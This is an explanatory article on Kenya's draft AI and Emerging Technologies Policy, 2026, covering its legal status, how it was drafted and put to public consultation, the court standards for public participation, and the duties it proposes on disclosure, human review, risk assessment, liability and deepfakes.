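# Kenya's first national AI policy

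## What the policy is and how far it has got

The Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, 2026 is a draft of what would be the country's first national policy on developing, using and overseeing artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry), which leads the work, published the draft on 21 July 2026 and took public comments until 4 August. The Cabinet had yet to approve it when the latest reports appeared in late November and early December 2026, so it is not yet binding.

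In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026), Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy asked for amendments to specific provisions and promised to use them in its review. In late November John Tanui, the principal secretary (the senior civil servant) in charge of ICT, told a National Assembly committee that the draft would go to Cabinet by December 2026, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. In a speech that an official read out for him at a regional workshop in Nairobi, the minister, Cabinet Secretary William Kabogo, said Kenya was "in the final stages" of developing the policy. The Standard had reported the speech by 3 December, in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*. No Cabinet decision had come to light by 5 December.

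"Final stages" is a loose phrase. The ministry had already used it two months earlier with a Senate committee that reported on 7 October, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026) gave the first target date for the finished policy as June 2026, but by then the ministry had not even published the draft.

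The policy is still a draft, but someone who followed the story only through the Kenyan press could easily think it is in force. Three days after publication, Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*, wrote that the government had "unveiled" the country's first AI policy and was "introducing new safeguards". Most of the article is in the present tense, with verbs such as "requires" and "provides". Yet Ogada also mentions that the ministry wants the public's views and that an AI Governance Act would later give the safeguards legal backing, neither of which would make sense if the rules already applied. In October a short item on Radio Generation's *digital policy news* page called the policy "the country's first comprehensive framework on AI" and left out the word "draft". That is a fair description of what the ministry is trying to write, but readers can't tell from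 it that the ministry has not finished.

A second source of confusion is that Kenya already has a national AI strategy, which journalists sometimes call a policy. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* is about the strategy, but describes Kenya as the 16th African country to adopt "a national AI policy". If the strategy counted as a policy, Kenya's first national AI policy would be more than a year old.

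### Strategy, policy, bill and act

Four kinds of document come up in any account of AI rules in Kenya, and only an act binds the public.

| Document | What it is | Legal force | Kenya's example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan of goals and programmes for a set period | Creates no legal duties; guides the government's own work | The National AI Strategy (Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030), launched in March 2025 |
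| Policy | A statement of what the government intends and which principles it will follow | Creates no legal duties; guides officials and the people who draft laws | The draft policy, which Cabinet has yet to approve |
| Bill | A proposed law | None until Parliament passes it and the president signs it | The AI Bill (Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026), which Senator Karen Nyamu sponsors |
| Act | A bill that has become law | Binds everyone it covers; regulators and courts can enforce it | No AI act exists; the nearest is the Data Protection Act, 2019 |

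*Public Policy Formulation Process in Kenya* (2018), published by the Kenya Institute for Public Policy Research and Analysis (KIPPRA), a state research body, describes a policy as "a statement of government intention". Such a statement is not binding because, under Article 94(5) of the Constitution, only Parliament can make provisions with the force of law, unless the Constitution or a statute gives that power to someone else. A ministry can issue binding regulations where an act allows it to, but it cannot create new duties for private companies by publishing a policy, however firmly worded. Issaias and Khaoma, two lawyers at the firm Bowmans, also conclude in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that this draft does not itself create legally binding obligations.

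A bill is closer to law than a policy is, but it has no more force while it is pending. Bowmans' *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* explains that the AI Bill began in the Senate and that, because it concerns county governments, the National Assembly must also consider it before it can go to the president.

A policy can still affect what ministries do once Cabinet approves it, because they can follow it in areas they already control, such as what they buy, what they fund and which bills they draft. Issaias and Khaoma advise companies to start checking their AI systems against the draft now. A law firm stands to gain from that advice, but it is reasonable because the draft is the best available guide to what the ministry would put in a law.

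Policy normally comes before law, according to *A Guide to the Legislative Process in Kenya* by the Kenya Law Reform Commission, the state body that helps to prepare legislation. The reason is that a government should settle what it wants before it writes duties and penalties. But the AI Bill appeared while the ministry was still working on its AI policy, and researchers at CIPIT, part of Strathmore University in Nairobi, questioned the timing for that reason in *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*.

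### How Kenya adopts a policy

A policy usually starts in a ministry, where officials identify a problem, study it and write a draft. They must then consult the public on the draft, because the Constitution requires public participation in policy-making. The ministry revises the draft and sends it to Cabinet with a memorandum asking for approval. KIPPRA's guidelines for policy writers include a standard format for this memorandum.

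A sessional paper often follows, which is a policy document that the government lays before Parliament for members to debate and, if they choose, adopt. Kenya's counties have a similar process. According to the County Toolkit, a government guide for county officials, a policy can begin as a brief, then become a green paper on the technical issues, a memorandum to the county executive and finally a white paper, or sessional paper, which the county assembly approves.

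The revised foreign policy is a recent national example. Kenya's Cabinet approved it in January 2025, and the steps to follow included amendments to the Foreign Service Act, new regulations and a sessional paper in Parliament, according to its *Cabinet Resolution* (2025). The *Kenya Policy on Public Participation* (2023), from the Office of the Attorney-General and Department of Justice, also took the form of a sessional paper, No. 3 of that year.

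It is unclear whether the AI policy would go to Parliament as a sessional paper. The ministry's July notice does not say, and the timetable Tanui gave MPs goes straight from Cabinet to work on a government AI bill from January 2027. A sessional paper would let MPs and senators debate the policy before a bill reaches them, and would make it harder for a later minister to drop the policy quietly. But a sessional paper is only a statement of intention, even after Parliament adopts it, so legal duties would still have to come from an act.

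The draft policy has been through public comment, but Cabinet has not yet approved it. If Cabinet approves it, it will probably announce the decision in a statement after a meeting, as it did in June 2026 when it adopted a national policy on business process outsourcing (Radio Generation, *Cabinet establishes AI committee, approves BPO policy to drive digital jobs*). At the same meeting, Cabinet set up its own standing committee on AI.

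### What already governs AI

Until that happens, people who build or use AI in Kenya work under a strategy, a data protection law, and some standards and sector rules.

The National AI Strategy has the widest scope. It runs from 2025 to 2030, and OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) entry lists seven priorities:

- AI digital infrastructure
- data
- research and innovation
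- talent development
- governance
- investment
- ethics, equity and inclusion

The Standard counts six pillars, apparently because it treats data and governance as one. The aim is to make Kenya a regional leader in AI research and use. The main fields of application include healthcare, agriculture, education and public services. Germany, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom supported the work through their development and foreign-affairs agencies. The strategy's estimated cost is about 152 billion shillings, for which the current budget has no dedicated line.

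The strategy lacks rules. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that the strategy openly acknowledges the absence of a dedicated legal framework for AI and expects regulation to develop gradually as more of the economy adopts the technology. The draft policy is one of the next steps in that process. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* treats the strategy as the basis for the draft policy and for the other laws and institutions Kenya still has to put in place.

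The Data Protection Act, 2019 does impose duties, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) enforces it. The Act covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, whatever technology an organisation uses to process it. An AI company that trains a model on customer records is subject to it, just as a bank with a filing system is. Ogada lists compliance with the Act among the new policy's demands, but that duty dates from 2019 and does not depend on the draft.

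The most relevant part for AI is section 35. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or significantly affects them in some other way. Take a lending app that turns down a borrower with no human involved. There are exceptions, including consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but the lender would still have to notify the borrower, who could then ask it to reconsider. In July 2026 the ODPC also issued a draft guidance note on how the Act applies to AI at each stage, from the collection of data to the handling of breaches, as Capital FM reported in *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*

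The ministry told MPs in November that the Act applies to foreign firms that process Kenyans' personal information. John Kiarie, who chairs the committee, asked how Kenya would handle lawsuits and investigations involving such firms, and what help it would need from other countries. The Act is harder to enforce against a company that has no office or assets in Kenya.

Standards are weaker still. In 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards, a state body, sought comment on a draft code of practice for AI applications, which offers guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Capital FM describes the country's AI standards as voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law unless a contract or regulation requires compliance.

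Some regulators have started to write AI rules for their own sectors. iAfrica gives three examples. The Central Bank's draft risk guidelines ask banks using advanced AI to consider whether they can explain its results and whether it is biased. The Media Council requires outlets to disclose AI-assisted editorial content, and the Judiciary has a draft AI policy.

### The gap the draft policy would fill

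The main gap is that the only general law with real force, the Data Protection Act, covers personal data, while many of the problems with AI concern other things. Capital FM names safety, accountability and harmful synthetic content, such as fake videos of real people. The Ministry of Health uses AI to help read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The Act governs what happens to the patient's image and records, but it was not written to settle how much testing such a system needs before a clinic relies on it, or who should be held responsible for a missed case. The Kenya Meteorological Department is piloting AI rainfall forecasts for farmers. Such forecasts can involve hardly any personal data, so the Act does little to help a farmer who plants at the wrong time because of a bad one. Other laws on health or negligence might help in either case, but none deals specifically with AI.

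The other gap is coordination. Each regulator can deal with AI only in its own field, and they are moving at different speeds. Two Bowmans lawyers quoted by iAfrica see momentum in the activity but worry about "harmonisation", or whether the separate rules will fit together. According to Ogada, Tanui has said that the policy addresses gaps in governance, infrastructure and coordination. The draft would do this by serving as the common reference for later AI laws and by proposing which existing laws to change and which new ones to write. The delay matters more than it would for an ordinary policy paper because the ministry does not plan to start on its own AI bill until the policy has gone to Cabinet.

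## How the draft was written and put to the public

The ICT ministry led the drafting and worked with two partners. The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a think tank on technology policy, was the implementing partner, and the British High Commission in Nairobi paid for the process and offered expertise. A committee of officials and outside experts wrote the text. The draft came out eight months after the opening workshop, and the public then had 14 days to comment.

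### From workshop to draft

KICTANet's work on a national AI policy began before the ministry's. *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy* (Waweru, 2025) reports that in June 2025 KICTANet signed an agreement to co-develop a policy with MindHYVE.ai, a Californian AI company, and DV8 Infosystems, MindHYVE's integration partner. The ministry did not sign the agreement. Later reports on the drafting mention neither company, so they probably did not contribute to the text.

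The ministry's process began with an inception workshop in Nairobi on 18 November 2025. Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for cybersecurity, gave the keynote, and participants then split into groups on ethics, data governance, innovation and regulation. The organisers wanted these groups to shape the policy's core chapters, according to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025).

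In January 2026 the ministry launched the technical committee, with members from government, universities, civil society, startups and international partners. iAfrica lists five phases in the committee's work plan: scoping and stakeholder engagement, drafting, consultations, finalisation and implementation. The committee planned roundtables for February, substantial drafts by March and a finished policy by June. Mary Kerema, the ministry's secretary for e-government and the digital economy, said the policy would be the framework from which the country could develop strategies, but the National AI Strategy was already almost a year old.

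Khusoko, a business news site, covered one of the roundtables, where officials, companies and technologists met months before the public could read a draft. Speakers wanted the government to build shared public datasets, especially in health, because startups were spending scarce capital on collecting or cleaning their own. They also asked for predictable rules for investors. One speaker warned against a brilliant policy with no resources behind it, while officials said private money should lead.

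On 9 March the ministry launched a national dialogue to ask the public how Kenya should govern AI, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy announced Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Policy*. The committee then missed its June target.

*Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities and risks*, an undated article in The Standard, makes the order of events less clear. It reports that Kata told a meeting at Daystar University that officials were still validating the draft and that public participation would start once the principal secretary and the minister had approved it. His account makes most sense if he spoke before 21 July. If he spoke later, he must have meant a second round of participation, which no other source mentions.

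### The British role

Wilfred Omondi, an emerging technology adviser at the High Commission, told iAfrica that Britain's role was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed. The reports do not include the amount of British funding. Omondi also called the policy "a collective effort".

Supporters present the money as part of a wider partnership between Kenya and Britain on responsible AI. Khusoko said the money showed Britain's commitment to ethical, inclusive and transparent AI governance in Africa. But Khusoko and iAfrica describe the arrangement in almost the same words, which suggests that both drew on a press release. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of how it worked.

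Published criticism addresses foreign influence on Kenya's digital sector in general, not this draft. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* draws on research with officials, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society leaders. It identifies the market dominance of international corporations, unequal access to infrastructure, and Kenya's limited capacity to regulate as problems. Limited capacity is relevant to the drafting because a ministry that cannot pay for its own policy process depends on outside funding. A donor can influence a policy by choosing which partner and which workshops to fund, even if it writes none of the text.

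There is no evidence that Britain steered the text, and the National AI Strategy also had foreign backers. Still, the arrangement fits poorly with the draft's stated aim of "strategic autonomy". At the roundtable, one speaker said the output should be relevant to "the donor" as well as to investors and startups. The ministry could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the funding terms and any advice from British experts.

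### Fourteen days and a template

The consultation ran from 21 July to 4 August. People could send comments by e-mail or to an office in central Nairobi. *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026), a Capital FM report carried by allAfrica, also mentioned an online platform and called the exercise "nationwide". In an appeal published on 28 July, halfway through the period, Kabogo invited every citizen to take part.

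The ministry's *Call for Comments* required written submissions to follow a template. For each point, the commenter had to identify the section, copy the exact text of the provision, write the exact wording of an amendment and give a reason. This format lets officials sort comments by clause and quickly see what each person wants, but it makes commenting much harder for people with no drafting experience. A content moderator who thinks the draft neglects her working conditions, for example, would have to find the right paragraph in a long policy document and write a replacement for it. If her complaint is that the draft leaves something out, there may be no provision to copy.

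The format suits law firms, large companies, industry associations and NGOs with policy staff. Some individuals can get help from such groups. In January 2025, for instance, KICTANet asked its members for views on the draft National AI Strategy, using the ministry's template, and offered to compile and forward them (KICTANet's *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030*). For the AI policy, KICTANet was helping to run the drafting, so it could still collect criticism but no longer as an outsider.

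The two-week consultation was also too short for at least one group. The Commonwealth Educational Media Centre for Asia (CEMCA) launched a Kenyan student community on AI governance on 6 August, two days after the deadline. The launch ended with a call for the students to consider a joint submission to the "ongoing" consultation, according to CEMCA's *Kenya Strengthens Youth Participation in AI Governance through Commonwealth Student Community*.

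The AI notice mentions no public forum, but other Kenyan ministries have held or planned forums on their policies. Officials held public forums and took written comments on the draft intellectual property policy, which was open for comment in the same month, according to Capital FM's *Kenyans Given Until July 31 to Submit Views on New Intellectual Property Policy*. In 2025 the State Department for Trade extended the comment period on its e-commerce policy by two weeks and planned a forum that people could attend in person or online, according to People Daily's *Govt extends public participation period on Kenya's e-commerce policy* (2025).

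South Africa allowed 60 days for public comment on its own draft AI policy, according to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026). It has since withdrawn the draft, as shown by the title of a South African journal article, *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

Laban Ayiro, Daystar's vice chancellor, called for a structured process with "the right audience at the table", arguing that a hall full of people who know nothing about AI would give obvious answers. He has a point on technical questions, but a borrower who cannot explain how a lending model works can still tell officials what happened when it rejected her loan application.

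One participant that published its views was the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a regional NGO. Kambua (2026) summarises its submission in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. Most of the submission concerns the draft's content, but some of it is about who has a say. CIPESA asked for civil society to be represented on the steering committee, the top decision-making level, and for data workers to be included in high-level discussions. It also wanted accessible language and more spending on digital literacy, so that people outside the field could take part.

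The outcome of these requests is unknown, as no official count of submissions or list of resulting changes had come to light by 5 December. In its notice, the ministry promised only that comments would "inform" the review. Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation* reported a stronger promise, that the government would incorporate the feedback into the final policy.

### What the courts require

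Article 10 of the Constitution requires public consultation on policies but does not set a minimum number of days or a particular format. Judges decide case by case whether people had reasonable notice, enough information and a real chance to influence the decision.

The closest precedent for a ministry is a dispute over tobacco rules. British American Tobacco challenged the health ministry's 2014 regulations, and along with another manufacturer it complained that the minister had not engaged stakeholders and the public. The High Court and the Court of Appeal found public participation adequate, and the Supreme Court dismissed the companies' case in 2019 (*British American Tobacco Kenya PLC v Cabinet Secretary*). The Supreme Court also accepted that the public can participate through written submissions and that oral hearings are not always needed.

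Courts can disagree about whether public participation was adequate, as they did over the Finance Act 2023. The High Court found it adequate. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal struck down the whole Act, partly because Parliament had added sections after the public gave its views and had not explained why it accepted or rejected proposals (Oraro, *The Finance Act 2023 is Constitutional*, 2024). The Supreme Court reversed that result in October 2024. According to EY, it considered it desirable for Parliament to give reasons but did not make this a legal duty.

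Two High Court judgments of November 2026 were less favourable to the government. In one, Justice Roselyne Aburili quashed President William Ruto's creation of seven state departments but gave the government six months to redo the process. She found no evidence that the government had told Kenyans about the proposal, given them information on its justification and cost, or let them influence it beforehand. "Meaningful participation presupposes access to information," she said, according to The Standard. Parliament had invited public views on the people nominated to run the departments, but she held that this could not replace participation on whether the departments should exist.

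The other judgment concerned a 2% fee on transactions in the national health information system. Justice Reuben Nyakundi found that the government had not properly involved the public, especially key people in the health sector, before introducing the fee. He also questioned how officials had calculated it. Kahawatungu reported that the judge gave them 120 days to hold a lawful process and told them to publish an impact statement with any new fee. He left the fee in place in the meantime because the system handles about 26,000 claims a day.

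### How a challenge to the AI policy might go

A challenger could not credibly claim that there was no public participation, because the ministry published the full draft, announced a deadline and invited comments before Cabinet took a decision. Justice Aburili found far less than that for the seven departments. A stronger argument would be that most people had no real opportunity to comment. This would need evidence, such as a group's unsuccessful request for more time, or proof that the ministry left out the people the policy would affect most. The health fee judgment would support this argument, because the court found that general publicity was not enough when key stakeholders had not been heard.

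A challenger could also target the proposed National Council. In the case of the seven departments, the judge expected the government to disclose the reasons for new bodies, their functions, their relationship with existing ones and their cost. A challenger could check whether the draft included each of these details for the Council.

The ministry could answer that the consultation was only the last step, after the workshop, the roundtables and the national dialogue. The tobacco case supports the ministry's reliance on written comments, and the Finance Act ruling suggests that it need not give reasons for every comment it rejects, although that ruling was about Parliament. The earlier events, however, took place before the public could read the draft, so attendees could say what they wanted from a policy but could not object to specific clauses.

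On the present evidence the ministry would probably win, but the case would be close. A court might find a challenge premature because Cabinet has not yet approved the policy. If the ministry lost, the November judgments suggest the court would give it time to repeat the consultation. But the ministry could not count on later hearings on an AI bill to make up for the flawed consultation, because Justice Aburili refused to let a later process cure an earlier defect.

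The government lost the case of the seven departments because it could not produce evidence of a proper process, so the ministry's records, such as attendance lists, copies of submissions and a table of responses, would matter more than officials' assurances. The template should make such a table easy to compile, because each comment already includes the relevant clause, the proposed wording and the reason.

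## What the draft covers and what it asks of developers and users

The draft policy would apply to AI in every sector of the economy and to some other new technologies. It covers the companies that develop AI systems, the organisations that use them (called deployers) and many firms in between, wherever they are based. They would have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, let them challenge important decisions and assess risky systems. The policy alone cannot make these duties binding. According to Kambua, section 3.5.1 of the draft commits the government to developing an AI and other Emerging Technologies Governance Act, and new legal duties would come from that act or from regulations.

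### Which technologies count

AI is in scope automatically. Another technology is in scope if it meets at least two of four tests, according to Khusoko:

- It is evolving rapidly.
- It could combine with other technologies.
- Existing law has gaps in dealing with it.
- It poses unresolved risks to ethics, safety or rights.

Khusoko gives blockchain, robotics, extended reality (which includes virtual reality) and quantum computing as examples. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds autonomous systems, advanced communications and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with an internet connection). It also describes the tests more loosely, as if one feature were enough, which would cover far more technologies.

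Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can, easily meet the criteria. It is less clear whether mobile money does, because Kenyans have used it for almost 20 years.

| Test | Quantum computing | Mobile money |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid evolution | Yes: the machines are improving quickly | Doubtful: Safaricom launched M-Pesa, the main service, in 2007, though new loan products keep appearing |
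| Combination with other technologies | Yes: researchers are trying to combine it with AI | Yes: lenders can feed transaction records into AI credit-scoring models |
| Gaps in existing law | Probably: Kenya has no dedicated law on it | Few: the National Payment System Act, 2011 covers payment services |
| Unresolved risks | Yes: a powerful enough machine could break common forms of encryption | Arguable: fraud and heavy borrowing persist, but regulators know these problems well |

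Mobile money clearly passes only one test, so whether it counts as an emerging technology depends on how broadly an official reads "unresolved risks". If fraud is such a risk, even a long-established payment service would qualify. A credit-scoring model that uses M-Pesa records would be in scope either way, because it is AI.

The combination test is the weakest of the four because almost any digital technology can combine with another. In practice, a technology would need to pass only one of the other three. The government could fix this by making the test for a gap in existing law compulsory, since a technology that current law handles well hardly needs a new framework. It could also publish a list of the technologies in scope, so that companies would not have to apply the tests themselves.

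Khusoko reports two exemptions. The first covers consumers who use AI tools for personal, non-commercial purposes, such as a student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem. The second covers research in controlled settings that does not affect the public. A university could test a diagnostic model on old scans in a laboratory, but it would probably lose the exemption once doctors used the results to treat patients.

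### Foreign companies

According to Issaias and Khaoma, the draft would cover a foreign provider, even one without a Kenyan office, if people in Kenya buy, deploy, access or rely on its AI system. It would also apply if the system's outputs are used in Kenya or have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya targets OpenAI, Meta in foreign AI models control plan* names two firms the rules could affect. The draft would also cover cloud companies, data-labelling firms and businesses that test or certify AI systems, according to Techpoint Africa.

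The two lawyers point out that the draft does not clearly make coverage depend on whether a company intends to serve the Kenyan market. Suppose a developer in Poland puts a free translation model online, and an import business in Kisumu downloads it to read contracts. The developer never looked for Kenyan customers and may not know it has any, but someone in Kenya has accessed its system. The words "direct and foreseeable" would not help the developer, because they limit only the part of the rule about effects.

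There is a good argument for a broad reach, because Kenya depends heavily on foreign AI and a law that covered only local firms would burden Kenyan startups but not their largest competitors. But a threshold would keep most of this benefit. The European Union's data protection law, for example, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A similar test would still cover OpenAI and Meta, which have many Kenyan users, but not the Polish developer.

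Under the draft, foreign companies might also be able to rely on their compliance with "substantially equivalent" foreign rules, after an assessment by the Cabinet Secretary. This could save a company from preparing two sets of documents for the same system. However, Issaias and Khaoma note that the criteria and process are still to come, so companies cannot yet know whether complying with the EU's AI Act, for instance, would be enough.

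Enforcement would be the hardest part. Kenya would first need an act that gives a regulator power over companies abroad. The regulator would need a contact at each company, so the act could require foreign firms to appoint a local representative, as the EU does for providers of high-risk AI. The regulator would also need access to evidence, such as records of how a company trained and tested a model, which might be stored abroad. Finally, it would need a penalty that companies could not ignore. They might be able to ignore a fine, because American courts, for example, do not normally enforce foreign governments' fines. The ministry told MPs that the Data Protection Act covers foreign firms, but that does not explain how Kenya would make them obey it.

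Courts in Kenya have been willing to hear such cases. According to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over claims by content moderators, the people who review and remove harmful posts. A separate ruling ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological support. But those moderators worked in Kenya, which gave the courts a strong local connection. A company whose only link to the country is a website could make a better argument against jurisdiction, and it might have no Kenyan assets for a court to seize.

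The government would have more influence over Kenyan customers than over foreign developers. It could refuse to buy systems from suppliers that break the rules, and it could require local banks and hospitals to obtain test results before they use foreign AI. This approach is practical, but much of the work would fall on Kenyan organisations. A large bank might get the test results it asks for, but a small clinic has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI and might have to stop using the product.

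### The guiding principles

Lawyers and journalists who have summarised the draft describe these principles between them, though the draft itself may group or word them differently:

- **Human control:** people keep responsibility for serious decisions.
- **Transparency:** people know when they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of what it decided.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the harm a system does.
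- **Safety and security:** developers test systems and protect them from attack.
- **Inclusion:** AI serves children, people with disabilities and speakers of Kenyan languages, and does not exploit them.
- **Proportionality:** riskier systems face stricter rules.
- **Responsibility over the whole lifecycle:** duties continue from design through to daily use.
- **Sustainability:** AI development takes account of its use of energy and water.
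- **Sovereignty:** Kenya keeps control over the systems and data it depends on.

CIPESA, a regional NGO, does not object to principles of this kind but wants the government to turn them into legally binding measures. The policy cannot do that alone, but it could commit the ministry to including specific rights in the future act. The public could then compare the bill with that commitment.

### The proposed duties

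The draft leaves the exact division of responsibility to later legislation, though existing law already covers some of these responsibilities.

| Proposed duty | Who would owe it | To whom | What already applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Deployers | Anyone who interacts with the system | No general AI disclosure law |
| Explain important decisions and let a human review them | Deployers, including public bodies | The person whom the decision affects | Data Protection Act, for fully automated decisions |
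| Protect personal data | Developers and deployers | The people whom the data describes | Data Protection Act |
| Assess and audit high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Regulators, on the public's behalf | Data Protection Act, for high-risk uses of personal data |
| Report serious failures and misuse | Developers and deployers | Regulators | Data Protection Act, for data breaches |
| Make synthetic media recognisable | Creators and probably platforms | Audiences | Media Council rules, for news outlets |
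| Protect children and other vulnerable groups | Developers and deployers | Members of those groups | Data Protection Act, for children's data; criminal law |
| Meet standards for data workers | AI companies and outsourcing firms | Data annotators and content moderators | General employment law |

### Disclosure, explanation and human review

People should know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, according to Ogada's summary of the draft. A chatbot can meet this requirement easily. The Kenya Revenue Authority's Shuru, which helps taxpayers file through WhatsApp, could comply with one line at the start of each conversation. But this disclosure would not much help a taxpayer who filed a wrong return because Shuru gave her bad advice.

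Techpoint Africa reports that, under the draft, disclosure should not replace the right to an explanation, human review or redress. These rights matter most to people who never talk to an AI system. Capital FM describes the disclosure duty as covering direct interaction, but a loan applicant may only fill in a form, which a model then scores without her seeing it. If the lender rejects her, she needs to know why and how to get a person to review the application.

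The existing right, in section 35 of the Data Protection Act, is narrower. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. A lender could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The draft would require human involvement in high-risk decisions about legal rights, health or public benefits, and Ogada describes a right to question or seek review of important algorithmic decisions in general. Together these could cover cases where a person formally approves a decision made mostly by a machine.

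Human review can still be a formality. An employee with hundreds of applications to review will often accept the machine's answer, especially if she has to justify every disagreement. A useful rule would give reviewers enough time, access to the reasons for a result and the authority to change it. Those reasons are hard to provide for some modern models, because even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a particular answer. A lender might then have to use a simpler model, which could be less accurate but would let the lender tell customers what counted against them.

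Public bodies would owe these duties too. The ministry told MPs in November that public bodies must remain accountable for decisions they make through automated systems, and it saw further uses for AI in immigration and law enforcement. The draft also proposes a public registry of the AI systems that government bodies use. Journalists and citizens could use it to find out that a system exists, but not whether it works well. In comments on the data regulator's separate draft guidance, CIPESA argued that people should be able to challenge a public body's AI decisions just as they can challenge a company's. This is especially important for public services because people who need a permit or a welfare payment can't go elsewhere, as a borrower can with lenders.

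### Personal data

The new framework would add to the duties in the Data Protection Act. According to Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*, it would strengthen safeguards for biometric, financial and health information and require developers to build in privacy from the design stage. For instance, a hospital app might have to process a scan without storing the patient's name.

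CIPESA wants officials to check sensitive systems before people start using them, and cites Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency. In 2025 the High Court found that Worldcoin had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data, but by then it had already scanned many people's eyes. Checks in advance could prevent this, but they would also delay harmless products if the regulator had too few staff to process applications quickly.

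### Grading systems by risk

The draft proposes risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. According to Techpoint Africa, high-risk systems would need impact assessments, independent audits, and stronger documentation, testing, monitoring and security. Lower-risk systems would face lighter duties, so a tool that recommends songs would not go through the same process as one that recommends cancer treatment, even if they used similar technology.

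Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert, told Capital FM that businesses would want clarity on which systems count as high-risk and what documents they would need before launch. Ogada mentions stricter controls for loans, recruitment, healthcare, insurance and government programmes, so systems in these areas are the most likely to count as high-risk. The ministry could publish worked examples now, even though policies normally leave the exact list to later law and a fixed list would soon go out of date. A startup that builds recruitment software needs to know before the act passes whether to budget for an auditor.

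Rights groups, by contrast, worry that the assessments will be too narrow. CIPESA wants mandatory human rights and gender impact assessments for high-risk systems. A recruitment tool could pass an assessment of accuracy and security but still reject women more often than equally qualified men. Broader assessments would cost companies more, but the cost is easier to justify for tools that affect someone's income or health.

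According to Khusoko, operators of AI systems already in use would have two years after the policy takes effect to complete a retrospective risk assessment, or three years if the system is high-risk. New systems would have to comply once supporting regulations come into force.

These dates do not fit together well. If the policy took effect in December 2026, the two-year period would end in December 2028. But most of the regulations would first need an act of Parliament, and the ministry plans to start work on its bill only in January 2027. Companies could spend much of the grace period without knowing what an assessment must contain, or even whether they have two years or three. It would make more sense for the grace period to start from the date of the regulations.

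The extra year for high-risk systems is debatable too. These systems take longer to assess, and a hospital cannot replace one quickly. But the extra year also leaves people exposed for longest to the systems that could hurt them most. It could also favour established products. The AI that the Ministry of Health already uses to read chest X-rays might have three years to comply, while a new and possibly safer competitor would have to comply at once.

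### Liability and incident reports

The lawyers Issaias and Khaoma say future legislation would divide liability among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users, and would deal with insurance and redress. They call this a significant shift towards shared accountability.

Shared liability can make it harder for the person harmed to get redress. Suppose a Nairobi employer uses foreign software that wrongly rejects older applicants. The developer trained the model, a vendor set it up and the employer chose the pass mark. If the law made each party liable only for its own share, a rejected applicant might have to work out which of them caused the problem without access to their records. A simpler rule would let her claim against the employer, which could then recover the money from the other two. CIPESA asks for clear responsibilities and effective redress, and this rule would provide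 both. Employers would object that they would be paying first for mistakes they did not make, but unlike the applicant, they chose the software and can negotiate a contract with the vendor.

The framework would also require AI failures, misuse, cyberattacks and safety events to be investigated and reported. If several hospitals reported the same error in a diagnostic tool, for example, a regulator could warn other hospitals. Companies may be reluctant to report honestly if doing so exposes them to lawsuits, so the act would need to settle how far claimants could use the reports in court.

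Developers might also owe duties to writers, musicians and local communities. The draft addresses the use of creative works and traditional knowledge in AI training, but Issaias and Khaoma's summary leaves open whether developers would need permission or have to pay.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Capital FM reports that a manipulated video appeared to show the television journalist Yvonne Okwara interviewing Jimi Wanjigi, a businessman and politician, about a lucrative investment. Korir Sing'oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, fell for and shared a fake video that carried CNN's name.

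The draft responds with transparency and authenticity requirements for synthetic media. Honest creators would probably label their work, but the people behind the investment video would not, because the scam depends on viewers believing it. Platforms would therefore have to find and mark much of the deceptive material, but so far the ministry is only seeking their cooperation.

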